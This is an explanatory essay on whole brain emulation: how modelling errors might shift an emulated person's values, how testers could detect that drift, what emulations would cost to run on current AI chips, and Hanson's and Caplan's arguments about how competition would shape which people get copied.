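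The experiment gave single doses to groups of about 45 people and measured the effects within hours, so it doesn't show what years of altered serotonin would do. Many people take citalopram for long periods, and to their friends, most seem to have much the same morals as before. Still, the experiment suggests that the weight a person gives to someone else's pain depends partly on serotonin levels. Whoever sets the strength of serotonin signalling in an emulation would also be adjusting that weight, probably without meaning to.

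Physical interference with the brain provides thinner evidence. Some Parkinson's patients have electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Their compulsions usually improve afterwards, most likely because they can take less medication. But the stimulation itself may cause compulsions in a minority, and patients make difficult choices more impulsively when the current is on. In the most famous case of brain injury, the American railway foreman Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848. His doctor reported that friends found this once steady man coarse and unreliable, "no longer Gage". The records are sparse, though, and he later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile, so he may have recovered a good deal. His case suggests that damage to one region can alter character while leaving speech and memory intact, and a scan with a small faulty patch could do the same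 to an emulation.

### Hunger, hormones and love

Even with a perfect scan and perfect update rules, an emulation would still need inputs. Besides sights and sounds, a living brain receives hormones through the blood, signals from the gut and heart, pain, touch, and the gradual effects of an ageing body. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation would need some of these body-wide signals to be encoded. Current models mostly leave out even similar chemical signals produced within the brain, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds that exist.

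An emulation that received no bodily signals might feel as if its glands had all failed at once. Its engineers would therefore have to simulate a body and decide how hungry the emulation gets, how much an injury hurts, how its stress hormones rise and fall, and whether it ages. Each setting influences what the emulation wants, so the engineers would be partly specifying its values, which copying a brain was supposed to make unnecessary.

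An emulation that could switch off its own pain would have no reason to pay to avoid a shock, but it is unclear whether it would care as much as before about other people's pain. In Crockett and colleagues' first study, citalopram increased the amount people would pay to prevent shocks both to themselves and to others. This hints that the two concerns share some mechanisms, but all the participants could still feel pain.

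Some people object more broadly that love, care and family belong to the biological body. Living people are fragile, they need comfort, and they will die. Love helps them get and give the care they need. A digital copy that needed less care might come to love less. The usual reply is that people with lifelong paralysis of all four limbs can love. If a perfect emulation of such a person's brain received similar signals, it is hard to see why it would stop loving anyone.

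The reply is right that love doesn't depend on being able to move. But it proves less about the rest of the body, because people with quadriplegia still have hormones, hunger and a limited lifespan, and many depend on other people's care more than most of us do. Better simulated chemistry could meet part of the objection, but not the part about circumstances. Even a perfect copy might discover that it no longer needed looking after, and living that way could change it.

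Critics also argue that a steady drip of cocaine would change a person's values even though the brain was the same. But cocaine works by changing how neurons signal to one another, so the example supports the idea that values depend on the brain, as long as "the brain" includes its chemistry.

### A copy that passes its interviews

Suppose a cautious bookkeeper becomes an emulation. The scan is perfect, but an error in the model of dopamine makes the copy learn 20 per cent too much from pleasant surprises and 20 per cent too little from unpleasant ones. Dopamine agonists similarly strengthen learning from rewards and weaken learning from punishments in Parkinson's patients, according to *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease*.

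For a week, people who knew the bookkeeper interview the copy. Her husband asks about their wedding, a colleague asks about tax rules, and a psychologist asks what it would do if it found a lost wallet. The copy gets everything right because its answers all draw on connections that formed before the scan.

Meanwhile it is learning. Let V be the most it would pay to take an even bet, with equal chances of winning and losing £100. The bookkeeper would have paid nothing, so V starts at zero. In a standard model of learning, each outcome r moves V by a small fraction α of the surprise, from V to V + α(r − V). If α is 0.01 for the original, it is 0.012 after a win and 0.008 after a loss for the copy. If life supplies one such outcome a day, then on an average day V changes by

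½ × 0.012 × (100 − V) − ½ × 0.008 × (100 + V) = 0.2 − 0.01V

The original's V would stay around zero, but the copy's climbs towards £20, reaching about £1.40 after a week and £19.50 after a year.

In one week, ordinary luck would typically move the original's V by about £2.60 in either direction, so no interviewer could detect a shift of £1.40. After a year, luck accounts for only about £7, and the copy can be told apart from the original. By then it may have moved the family's savings into risky shares, and it will have reasons to give if anyone asks. Correcting the rule would not restore the bookkeeper at once, because the copy has learned its taste for risk and would take about ten weeks to lose half of it.

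The numbers are invented, and a real error would probably affect many habits at once. The difference between the week and the year would remain, because the interviews mostly test what the scan captured, and the error affects what happens after the scan.

### How testers might catch the error

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that brain emulation has no standard tests. Testers of a human copy would naturally start with interviews. These would expose gaps in memory or a badly scanned region, but they rely on the copy to describe itself. Baumann-Vogel, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, collected questionnaires from 150 patients and 64 caregivers. Caregivers' ratings put excessive sexual behaviour at 55 per cent, while patients' own ratings put it at 17 per cent, and the researchers concluded that patients understate some of their problems.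 Testers should therefore also question relatives, and do so often. Barone and colleagues saw their patients only once a year, and acknowledged that they would have missed any disorder that came and went between visits.

Choices with real stakes would reveal more. A volunteer could do something like the shock experiment several times before the scan, and the copy could repeat it every month. Testers could also run a hundred copies of the bookkeeper separately for a week and average the results, which would reduce the variation due to luck to about 26p and make the £1.40 shift obvious. They would need to have measured her attitude to risk beforehand, and if emulations are people, they would be creating a hundred people for one test.

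Testers could also disturb the emulation and see whether it reacts as a person would, which Zanichelli and colleagues want for emulations generally. They might simulate a dose of citalopram and check whether the price of a shock rises by about as much as it did in the volunteers. A correct response would be good evidence that this part of the chemistry works, but weak evidence about the many signalling chemicals for which no well-studied drug exists.

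None of these tests fully accounts for how living people change too. The bookkeeper might have become bolder that year anyway, and since the scan destroyed her brain, there is no original to compare with the copy. Testers could instead emulate a few hundred people and compare them with similar people who stayed alive. Emulations that changed faster than the living people, or mostly in one direction, would point to a shared error. But the testers might see nothing wrong if each emulation drifted in a different direction at a normal speed, even though individual copies were turning into people their originals would have disliked.

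A copy's values are hardest to test in situations the original person never faced. There is no record, for example, of how a bookkeeper would have treated a thousand copies of herself, or used power over people who thought far more slowly than she did. Testing how the copy's values hold up over thirty years would also require thirty years of experience. Running the copy faster would shorten the wait only if everyone it dealt with ran faster as well.

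## How fast emulations could run, how many and at what cost

A copy of the bookkeeper would start with her memories and roughly her values, but as software it could do things no brain can. How much this matters depends on what it costs to run, and estimates differ widely. Hanson imagines emulations that are cheap and typically think a thousand times faster than people. In a 2026 estimate, they think at about human speed and cost $40,000 an hour to run.

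### What a mind gains by being software

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) lists ways a digital mind of any kind might outdo a human one. On faster hardware, a digital mind would have more thoughts in an hour. Even a 10 per cent speed advantage would give it more than an extra month of thinking each year. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through about 2.7 years every day.

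Copying a trained emulation would skip the two or three decades it takes to raise and educate a human worker. But a thousand copies can't always match one copy that thinks a thousand times faster, because some jobs are hard to divide. If n workers can share a fraction f of a job and must do the rest in sequence, they finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one worker would. This is Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to processors, but it also applies to copies. If 99 per cent of a job can be shared, a thousand copies finish it only about 91 times as fast as one.

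Emulations could also back themselves up. Hanson expects them to do this at least every five minutes of their own time, so a crash would erase a few minutes of memory. An employer could save a copy that was rested and keen, and return to it whenever later versions grew tired. A paused emulation needs only storage. At ordinary cloud prices, storing two petabytes, a plausible size for one emulation, costs about $40,000 a month. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes emulations that retire into storage and wake from time to time to see what has changed.

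To travel, an emulation would send its file to hardware elsewhere. A two-petabyte file would take about four and a half hours to send over a link that carries a trillion bits a second, so a first trip might be no quicker than a flight. Later trips could be much faster if the destination kept an old copy and needed only the changes.

Extra hardware helps an emulation less than engineered AI. Developers with more chips can train a larger AI, but an emulation has the same 86 billion neurons however many chips it runs on, so more chips can only speed it up or run more copies of it. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing might act like a larger working memory, but an emulation would need new neurons or connections to use it, and would then no longer be an unmodified copy.

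None of these abilities would make an emulation more intelligent, in the sense of understanding things the original person never could. A thousand fast copies of the bookkeeper might miss a proof that a gifted mathematician would find in an afternoon, but they could still get far more done than the original bookkeeper. Sotala calls this broader ability to achieve goals "optimization power", and it depends on time, resources and allies as well as intelligence.

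### The hardware for one brain

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the computing needed for a simple model of the human brain and for a more detailed one. The detailed model divides each neuron into five sections, tracks the electrical currents in each section, and has synapses that tire with use and recover within seconds. It updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times for each second of brain time. A neuron then takes about 3.45 million operations a second and a synapse about 80,000. For the whole brain, that comes to

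86 billion × 3.45 million + 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19

operations a second, and the synapses account for 98 per cent of them.

This model can't form lasting memories. The 2026 estimate adds long-term learning, which roughly doubles the computing power and memory required, to 3 × 10^19 operations a second and 5 petabytes. It measures hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use in large numbers. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second when it multiplies the grids of numbers inside a language model. Brain models can't use the circuits that do this, so each chip can do only 67 trillion operations a second for them. At that rate one emulation would need about 450,000 chips, and more in practice, because the chips would spend most of their time fetching the state of each synapse from memory.

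Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Most neurons fire at most a few times a second, so any one synapse receives no signal in more than 99.9 per cent of the simulation's time steps. When the next signal arrives, a formula can account for the skipped steps. This cuts the work per synapse about 800-fold, but it doesn't reduce the work of simulating each neuron. As Sandberg and Bostrom explained in 2008, a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one signal a second, gets a new input about every 0.1 milliseconds, so it has no idle steps to skip. Because of this and the overhead of handling signals, the overall reduction is between 10-fold and 50-fold.

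Further savings come from deleting the weakest synapses and from storing many of the numbers at half precision, which also doubles the chips' speed.

| | Operations a second | Memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model with learning | 3 × 10^19 | 5 petabytes | 450,000 or more |
| Updating synapses only when signals arrive, at half precision | about 10^18 | 3.5 petabytes | about 44,000 |
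| Also deleting about half the synapses | about 10^18 | 1.6 to 2 petabytes | 20,000 to 25,000 |

In the last two rows, memory determines the number of chips, since each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The computing alone would take about 10,000 chips. (The 2026 estimate puts this at 5,000, but it counts the benefit of half precision twice, once as fewer operations and once as faster chips.)

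The estimate's main figure is 20,000 chips, which can hold 1.6 petabytes. But it also puts the size of an emulation at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The 20,000-chip figure therefore assumes that engineers can discard about half to two-thirds of the data, mostly by deleting synapses.

Nobody has tested deleting the weakest half of the synapses in a realistic brain model. Synapses differ greatly in strength, so the weakest half may have little effect on what a person does next. But a synapse that is weak when the brain is scanned might have grown stronger as the person learned, and an emulation without it could slowly go wrong in ways that are hard to detect in interviews.

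Some brain simulations save computer memory by a method that emulations can't use. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. The program uses a rule to regenerate the same synapse whenever it is needed, so it doesn't have to store every one. Such a rule can produce a typical brain, but not the particular connections formed by one person's life.

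### The price of an hour's thought

An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. Without the deletions, the cost would be $75,000 to $125,000 an hour.

At human speed, $40,000 buys one hour of human-level work. At five times human speed, the highest practical speed in the 2026 estimate, it buys five hours at $8,000 each. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 200 times as expensive at human speed and 40 times as expensive at the higher speed. But five times human speed looks optimistic. If an emulation needs 10,000 chips to run at human speed, 20,000 chips could run it only about twice as fast, at $20,000 for each hour of work. Getting near five times human speed would require the saving from skipping idle synapses to be at the top of its range.

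One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. That stock could run about 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of it could run about 20.

Needing this much computing power would also make it hard for an emulation to spread by stealth. Sotala calculated that a digital mind needing 10^13 operations a second per copy might run 12,000 copies of itself on a large network of hijacked personal computers, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. If a copy needs 10^18, the whole network has only enough computing power to run one emulation at about an eighth of human speed, and the connections between the computers would be too slow even for that.

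### How the time step limits speed

Adding chips can't speed up an emulation indefinitely, because each 0.1-millisecond step depends on the results of the one before. The chips have 100 microseconds to compute each step and exchange signals at human speed, and 100/N microseconds at N times human speed.

With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. Adding chips would shorten the updates, but messages would take as long as before. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network, which is longer than the 1 microsecond a step would last at a hundred times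 human speed.

This limit is less strict than it looks, however, because signals take time to travel along nerve fibres and most don't have to arrive by the next step. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average delay was about 76 steps, though the shortest was one. The program used the delays to send signals in batches while it kept computing. Engineers who kept closely linked neurons on the same chip might be able to run an emulation at well over five times human speed, if they could pay for the additional chips.

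### Where Hanson's thousandfold speed comes from

In the chapter *Scales* of *The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals in electronics travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could use 10,000 such switches to work out whether a neuron fires, an emulation could run about a million times faster than a brain, as long as energy and cooling were cheap.

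He doesn't expect most emulations to run at that speed. Over a very wide range of speeds, he argues, thinking twice as fast costs twice as much, so each thought costs the same and the choice of speed depends on other considerations, such as communication delays. At a thousand times human speed, emulations up to 15 kilometres apart could still meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. According to another chapter, *Variations*, the first emulations run at about human speed, and most soon run at roughly 250 to 4,000 times that. The 2026 estimate is compatible with human speed, but it makes the later speeds look very difficult to reach.

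Much of the disagreement comes from how each calculation treats a neuron. Hanson allows one computation for each 20-millisecond reaction. The detailed model takes 200 steps in that time, and each step must wait for the one before it. That alone would reduce a million-fold speedup to about 5,000-fold. Hanson's reasoning also effectively gives every neuron its own circuits, all working at once, whereas an H100 shares its circuits among 4.3 million neurons.

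The two calculations also differ on memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's view that computing makes up most of the cost, and that memory becomes important only for emulations running at perhaps a ten-billionth of human speed. In the 2026 estimate, memory already makes up most of the cost at human speed, so running an emulation at half speed would save almost nothing. Both could be right, because a very slow emulation could keep its synapse data on cheap disks, while one that thinks as fast as a person needs that data in fast, expensive memory.

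If cost rose in proportion to speed, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would cost $40 million an hour at current prices and use 20 million H100s, half the world's stock. Hanson sets his scenario at a time when emulations have become cheap, "within perhaps a century", so it doesn't depend on current prices.

### What could make emulations cheaper or dearer

The biggest uncertainty is how much detail a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for a human brain at several levels:

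| What the model tracks | Operations a second | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| Individual neurons with simple firing rules | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Chemicals in each part of each neuron | 10^25 | 1 million |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

The model behind the $40,000 figure falls between the second and third levels. If an emulation had to track the chemicals inside neurons, all 40 million H100s together would be several thousand times too slow to run one person at human speed. That may overstate the problem, because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 updates a second even for chemicals, many of which change over minutes. Simpler neuron models would need less computing but not much less memory. Storing eight bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses would still take 1.4 petabytes,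 which would fill the memory of 17,000 chips.

Chips designed for emulation might do much better, since an emulation leaves most of an H100's computing power unused. Hanson assumes that his emulations run on such hardware. Today's closest equivalents are brain-inspired chips, which compute only when signals arrive and keep memory close to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point system can hold 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses, so a human brain would fill about 1,300 of them. Researchers still work with far smaller networks. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes a simulation of a worm's nervous system on one of Intel's chips, and notes that another brain-inspired machine, SpiNNaker, has simulated a small circuit of cortex in real time.

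Ordinary progress in hardware would also lower the price. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that the memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At that pace, an hour of human-speed emulation would fall from $40,000 to $200 in about 11 years. Speed would be harder to improve, because a fast emulation depends heavily on how quickly chips exchange data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this rate has grown only 1.4-fold every two years, while peak computing power has roughly tripled.

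The largest saving might come from distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation or parts of it. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate was that 10^15 operations a second, about a thousandth of what the emulation needs, would be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. One H100 can reach that speed on the kind of arithmetic neural networks use. Even if a distilled emulation needed ten chips, it would cost $20 an hour, less than many human workers cost, and Hanson's economy would look much more plausible.

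However, Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to do a brain's work, and reproducing a particular person may take more. The training data would have to come from the full emulation. Each second of its running would provide far more data if engineers could record the signals passing between brain regions than if they could record only what the emulation said and did. Imitating someone's next few seconds of behaviour might be fairly cheap, but to capture how her beliefs and attachments change over a year, they might have to run the full emulation through a year, perhaps many times, at about $350 million each time at human speed.

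A distilled network might also only imitate the person, like the language model trained on a diary, and so be least reliable in situations unlike those in its training data.

### Engineered AI on the same chips

The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. One per cent of the world's chips at the end of 2026 would support 20 emulations or 25,000 to 50,000 copies of the language model.

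The gap is wider still for a single task. A language model uses about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, to write a 2,000-word memo. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs between 3 and 9 cents. Even if the model used an additional hundred times as many tokens to plan and check its work, the total would be under $10. An emulation that took three hours to write the same memo would cost $120,000.

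This comparison is fair only if the two memos are equally good. In Hanson's scenario they wouldn't be, because he expects engineered AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. But as of late 2026, the best models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain.

Engineered AI also has every advantage an emulation gets from being software. Its developers can copy it, pause it, back it up and send it across the world. They can also use any method that works, as Sotala points out, while an emulation has to reproduce a brain that evolved under biological constraints, including the large parts that control a body. Emulations would have to get much cheaper to compete for general office work. Until then, employers would have little reason to pay for one unless the job needed a particular person.

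## How competition would shape who is copied and what they value

Hanson's economic argument assumes that hardware has become cheap enough for an hour of an emulation's work to be worth more than it costs to run, and that engineered AI hasn't already taken the jobs. He argues that competition would then decide which people have the most copies, and so which values are common.

### From one lawyer to a subsistence wage

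Hanson explained the mechanism in 1994 using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having copies, so she asks only whether the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If the going wage is well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware. Because lenders can pay for the copying, a lawyer with no savings can multiply as fast as a rich one.

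Suppose the hardware to run an emulation rents for £20 an hour and contract work pays £200. One emulated lawyer will make copies as long as they can earn at least £60, and another as long as they can earn £25. As the number of lawyers grows, clients pay less. The first lawyer stops copying when the wage reaches £60, and the second continues until it reaches £25. By then there are far more contract lawyers, most of them copies of the second lawyer, and many of the people who used to do the work have lost their jobs. In trades that no emulation has learned yet, lenders would pay to train a copy if its expected wage covered the training as well as the hardware.

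In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all emulations' wages to fall towards subsistence, the level that just covers the cost of their hardware. He thinks wages would be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time companies had scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until most people can only just support themselves. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist who rejects much of the rest of the book, agrees with this prediction. Writing at Econlib, he calls Malthus's model a "colossal failure" for biological humans, but thinks it would hold for minds that employers can copy like software.

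In Hanson's account, the emulation population can grow large without anyone wanting that outcome, as long as a lender wants the profit and one capable person in each trade agrees to be copied. This addresses an objection from Bill Woolsey, a commenter at Econlib, that Malthus relied on the human drive to have children and that emulations have no obvious reason to want as many emulations as possible.

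Once wages are this low, small differences in productivity matter a lot. Today someone who gets 5 per cent less done than a colleague might earn slightly less. But if an emulation earns £21 an hour and pays £20 of it in rent, a copy that gets 5 per cent less done earns £19.95 and can't afford to keep running.

### How quickly a small advantage takes over

Suppose a copy clan makes up 1 per cent of all emulations, and in each round of copying its numbers grow by a factor 5 per cent larger than everyone else's. Its odds, meaning its numbers divided by everyone else's, start at 1/99, and each round multiplies them by 1.05. After n rounds they are

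(1/99) × 1.05^n

At 99 per cent of the population, the clan's odds are 99 to 1, so 1.05^n must reach 99 × 99, or 9,801. That takes about 188.4 rounds, so the clan passes 99 per cent in the 189th.

| Rounds of copying | Clan's share of all emulations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 189 | 99% |

A clan's initial rarity does little to protect everyone else. A clan that began as one emulation in a billion would need 519 rounds, less than three times as many as the original clan. The size of the advantage matters more. The original clan would need 924 rounds with a 1 per cent advantage, but only 23 with a 50 per cent advantage.

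The example assumes that a clan's advantage stays the same as the clan grows more common, that copies keep the trait that produces it, that no law limits copying, and that all emulations compete for the same work. The last assumption is the least realistic. Hanson noted in 1994 that a large clan of near-identical minds might do badly in trades that need creativity. Different clans could therefore win in different trades, and he predicts that about a thousand clans would earn most of the wages.

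The time needed for 189 rounds depends on how often employers choose whom to copy. If they choose only when the population doubles, and it doubles every month, the takeover lasts almost 16 years. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two, and two years of monthly rounds would raise the clan's share to only about 3 per cent. But if employers choose every working day, and the emulations run a thousand times faster than people, 189 rounds take about four and a half hours. Hanson's scenario is closer to the second case, because he expects copies that last a day or less to do most of the work.

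Hanson's estimate of a monthly doubling is for the economy as a whole. He bases it partly on how quickly factories could reproduce their own machinery, which he puts at a few weeks to a few months, and partly on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan, in his ten-point critique at Econlib, calls this the book's "single craziest claim" and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. He argues that planning rules and shortages of raw materials would slow growth. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that earlier societies eventually overcame similar obstacles. Selection doesn't depend on who is right about growth, since a clan can also spread by replacing other emulations in a population that isn't growing.

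### The sort of people employers would copy

Hanson expects the founders of the successful clans to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, calm, outgoing, married and religious, and to get up early, because people with these traits are more productive today. They would also be workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours of each day they experience.

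Most emulations would feel middle-aged or older, because an employer could train one emulation, save it at its best, and make all later copies from that moment. Hanson puts this peak at a subjective age of 50 or more. Caspar Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, which lists the predictions about values in Hanson's book and adds some of its own, notes that people of 50 support war less than the young do and associate happiness more with peace than with excitement. Employers might later prefer to scan children, who could adapt more easily to an emulated world. Oesterheld fears that this would favour ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely than other children to be psychopathic themselves.

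Many of these predictions rely on correlations among living people, and even a weak correlation can matter when selection is very strict. Suppose the correlation between conscientiousness and productivity were only 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. If the founders were the most productive thousand of eight billion people, and both traits followed bell curves, the average founder would be more conscientious than about 86 per cent of humanity. About one founder in seven would still be less conscientious than the average person.

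That calculation assumes that the correlation holds for very unusual people in a very unusual workplace. Early risers may do well today partly because offices open at nine, but an emulation's employer can set its clock to any hour. If married people are more productive only because productive people are more likely to find a spouse, employers who scanned the most productive people would still end up with many married ones. But they would have no reason to favor married copies over single copies of the same person later.

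### Copies that last an afternoon

Hanson uses the term "spur" for a copy that starts work in the morning and ends or retires by the evening. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose hospital starts every copy from the same rested state and deletes it when it gets tired, so she never needs to sleep again. Hanson reckons that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, or about 6 per cent after an hour, and he expects many tasks to last about an hour.

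The employer loses anything the spur learned during the day, but Hanson estimates that for suitable tasks spurs reduce costs by a factor of two or three, a much larger advantage than the 5 per cent in the example. If willingness to make spurs let a clan multiply twice as fast as the others, the clan would grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in 14 rounds. Hanson's prediction that emulations would accept short-lived copies follows more directly from his economics than his other predictions about values do.

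Using spurs, copies that are deleted after a few hours' work, requires people who can think of deletion as Robin Hanson does. In 1994 he compared it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because only the experiences since copying are lost. Reason's reviewer was unconvinced and expected the deletion of copies to cause serious conflict, though a copy with a few hours to live would have little chance to organise a revolt. A person who accepts deletion before being copied may also feel differently as a copy about to be deleted. However, employers would quickly find out whose spurs refused deletion and stop copying those people.

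Leisure might survive. Hanson argued in 1994 that in the long run selection favours whatever gives a line of copies the best financial return, and rest can be a good investment. Emulations that made copies simply because they liked having them would eventually lose out, because they would spend money on copies that didn't earn it back. He thought the desire for children would be among the hardest to change, even though raising a child would be a poor investment when an employer could copy a trained adult.

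### What poverty might do to them

Hanson also expects poverty to change emulations' values. He thinks that hunter-gatherers valued sharing, leisure and variety, and that farming required strong social pressure to make people accept hard work, hierarchy and self-control. As people grow rich, they feel this pressure less and drift back towards foragers' values. Emulations on subsistence wages would instead move towards farmers' values. They would care more about honour, order, religion and self-sacrifice, and less about self-expression, travel, art and political participation. They would be more comfortable with war and inequality, and less troubled by the domination of foreigners, slaves and animals. Their attitudes to sex, however, would stay closer to foragers'.

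Caplan objects that income barely correlates with conservatism, and that rich people tend to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson answers that he was using "conservative" in a particular sense, explained in the book, and that he had cited strong correlations between nations' wealth and their cultures.

Even if those correlations are real, poverty would be different for emulations. Hanson says they need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or exhaustion, and could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. If farmers became strict and deferential because a bad harvest could kill their children, emulations, with no harvests and few children, might not do the same. The prediction that they would is stronger if long hours and dependence on an employer produce such values, because emulations would have plenty of both. Comparisons between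 countries can't easily distinguish these explanations, since poor countries tend to have all of these conditions together.

### What living as software might do

Some of the predictions on Oesterheld's list would apply even to rich emulations that nobody had selected. People often play down harm they benefit from, and emulations don't eat meat or need medicines tested on animals, so they might care about animals more than humans do. They might care less about nature, because its destruction wouldn't kill them. They would hardly think a mind matters less because it runs on a computer. They might also come to see consciousness as a matter of degree, since minds would run at different speeds and some might be incomplete.

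An emulation would typically be created to do a particular job, so Hanson expects it to identify strongly with that job. Oesterheld adds that it would have less reason than a human child to resent being created, because an earlier version of itself made the decision, knowing fairly well what the life would be like. That applies only where emulations can refuse to be copied.

Some of these arguments contradict each other. Poverty is supposed to make emulations care less about animals, but freedom from farming is supposed to make them care more. Oesterheld suggests that emulations who rarely suffer may care less about others' suffering, but also that having no children may make them more compassionate. Nobody has measured these effects, so it is impossible to say which would be strongest.

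Oesterheld warns that the arguments should shift probabilities by "single percentage points at most". If someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that emulations would care more about animals than we do, the point about farming might raise it to 53. He was partly thinking of the harder problem of guessing the values of emulations in civilisations elsewhere in the universe, but he considered predictions for Earth very difficult too. His warning suits the arguments about nature and animals, but it seems too cautious for the acceptance of spurs, because employers would have a large and direct reason to choose people who accept spurs over people who don't.

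### Could competition remove happiness or consciousness?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this argument much further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He contrasted beings that spend some of their resources on things they enjoy for their own sake with beings that spend everything on multiplying. The second kind need only start as a small minority, such as the clan with 1 per cent of the population in the earlier example. Their 5 per cent advantage could come from spending on multiplying what the others spend on fun.

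In one of Bostrom's scenarios, life consists entirely of work. He suggested that humour, play, art and good conversation may have evolved partly to show off intelligence or health to possible mates and allies. If employers and partners could measure such qualities directly, these displays would waste time, and people who enjoyed them would be at a disadvantage. In another scenario, uploaded minds gradually replace their mental abilities with standard modules bought from specialists. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that trade with one another, and it could be enormously productive with no conscious beings left to benefit. Bostrom offered these as possibilities, and thought that only a singleton, a single decision-making power with no effective rival, could reliably prevent them.

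Selection among copies of existing people could make humour rarer, since some people have less of it than others. It could not remove consciousness, because if faithful emulations are conscious at all, every candidate is. Removing consciousness would take large changes to the design of the mind, and Hanson thinks brains are too complex for emulations to lose major human capacities easily. He thinks weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenthood are more likely.

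He also doubts that the things we enjoy are as useless as Bostrom's first scenario assumes. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he points out that workers who take breaks get more done and that a wandering mind sometimes notices problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form relationships, which help them at work. Human habits survived because they once made our ancestors more competitive, so he expects employers to adapt these habits before discarding them. This is a good argument about the early years of emulation, but it doesn't show that each habit would still be worth keeping after a long period of redesign, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

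### Docile workers and slaves

Caplan thinks Hanson's method is self-defeating because it predicts what emulations will do from what people generally do, while Hanson also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he thinks the whole analysis depends on who is emulated and that no standard theory covers this.

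Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan went through them at Econlib and judged Hanson about 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same remarks, and said that half of those alleged errors followed from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be robot-like. The exercise is weak evidence of who is right, but it shows that many of the book's details depend on the type of person employers copy.

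To show how much people can vary and still be recognisably human, Hanson points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He also thinks that extreme docility is bad for business, because the most productive people today show initiative and manage relationships well. Both men are probably right about some jobs. An employer might well prefer the most docile candidate to check a million identical forms, but would want someone with more initiative to run the firm.

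Caplan (2016) goes on to argue that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Most humans would feel little sympathy for them, so the law wouldn't protect them, and their owners would choose docile personalities from the start. Employers could also run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out what they were capable of, then threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it did less. Caplan says slave owners in the past lacked such good information, and so wasted effort punishing people who were already doing their best. His example of terror producing complex work is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution if they failed. (Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he doesn't regard this future as cruel.)

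In reply, Hanson says that threats of pain motivate people well only in routine physical work. Caplan answers that the research behind this claim studied workers who were free to quit. Hanson's own economics provides a stronger argument. An owner's profit from a slave is the value of the slave's work minus the cost of upkeep, and if free emulations already work for little more than their hardware costs, hardly any profit is left. Slavery would then be profitable only if terror got more work out of an emulation than a wage does. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Caplan's post, doubted that human owners could supervise emulations closely enough to achieve this. An owner who checks on very fast emulations once a day leaves them alone for years of their own time between visits.

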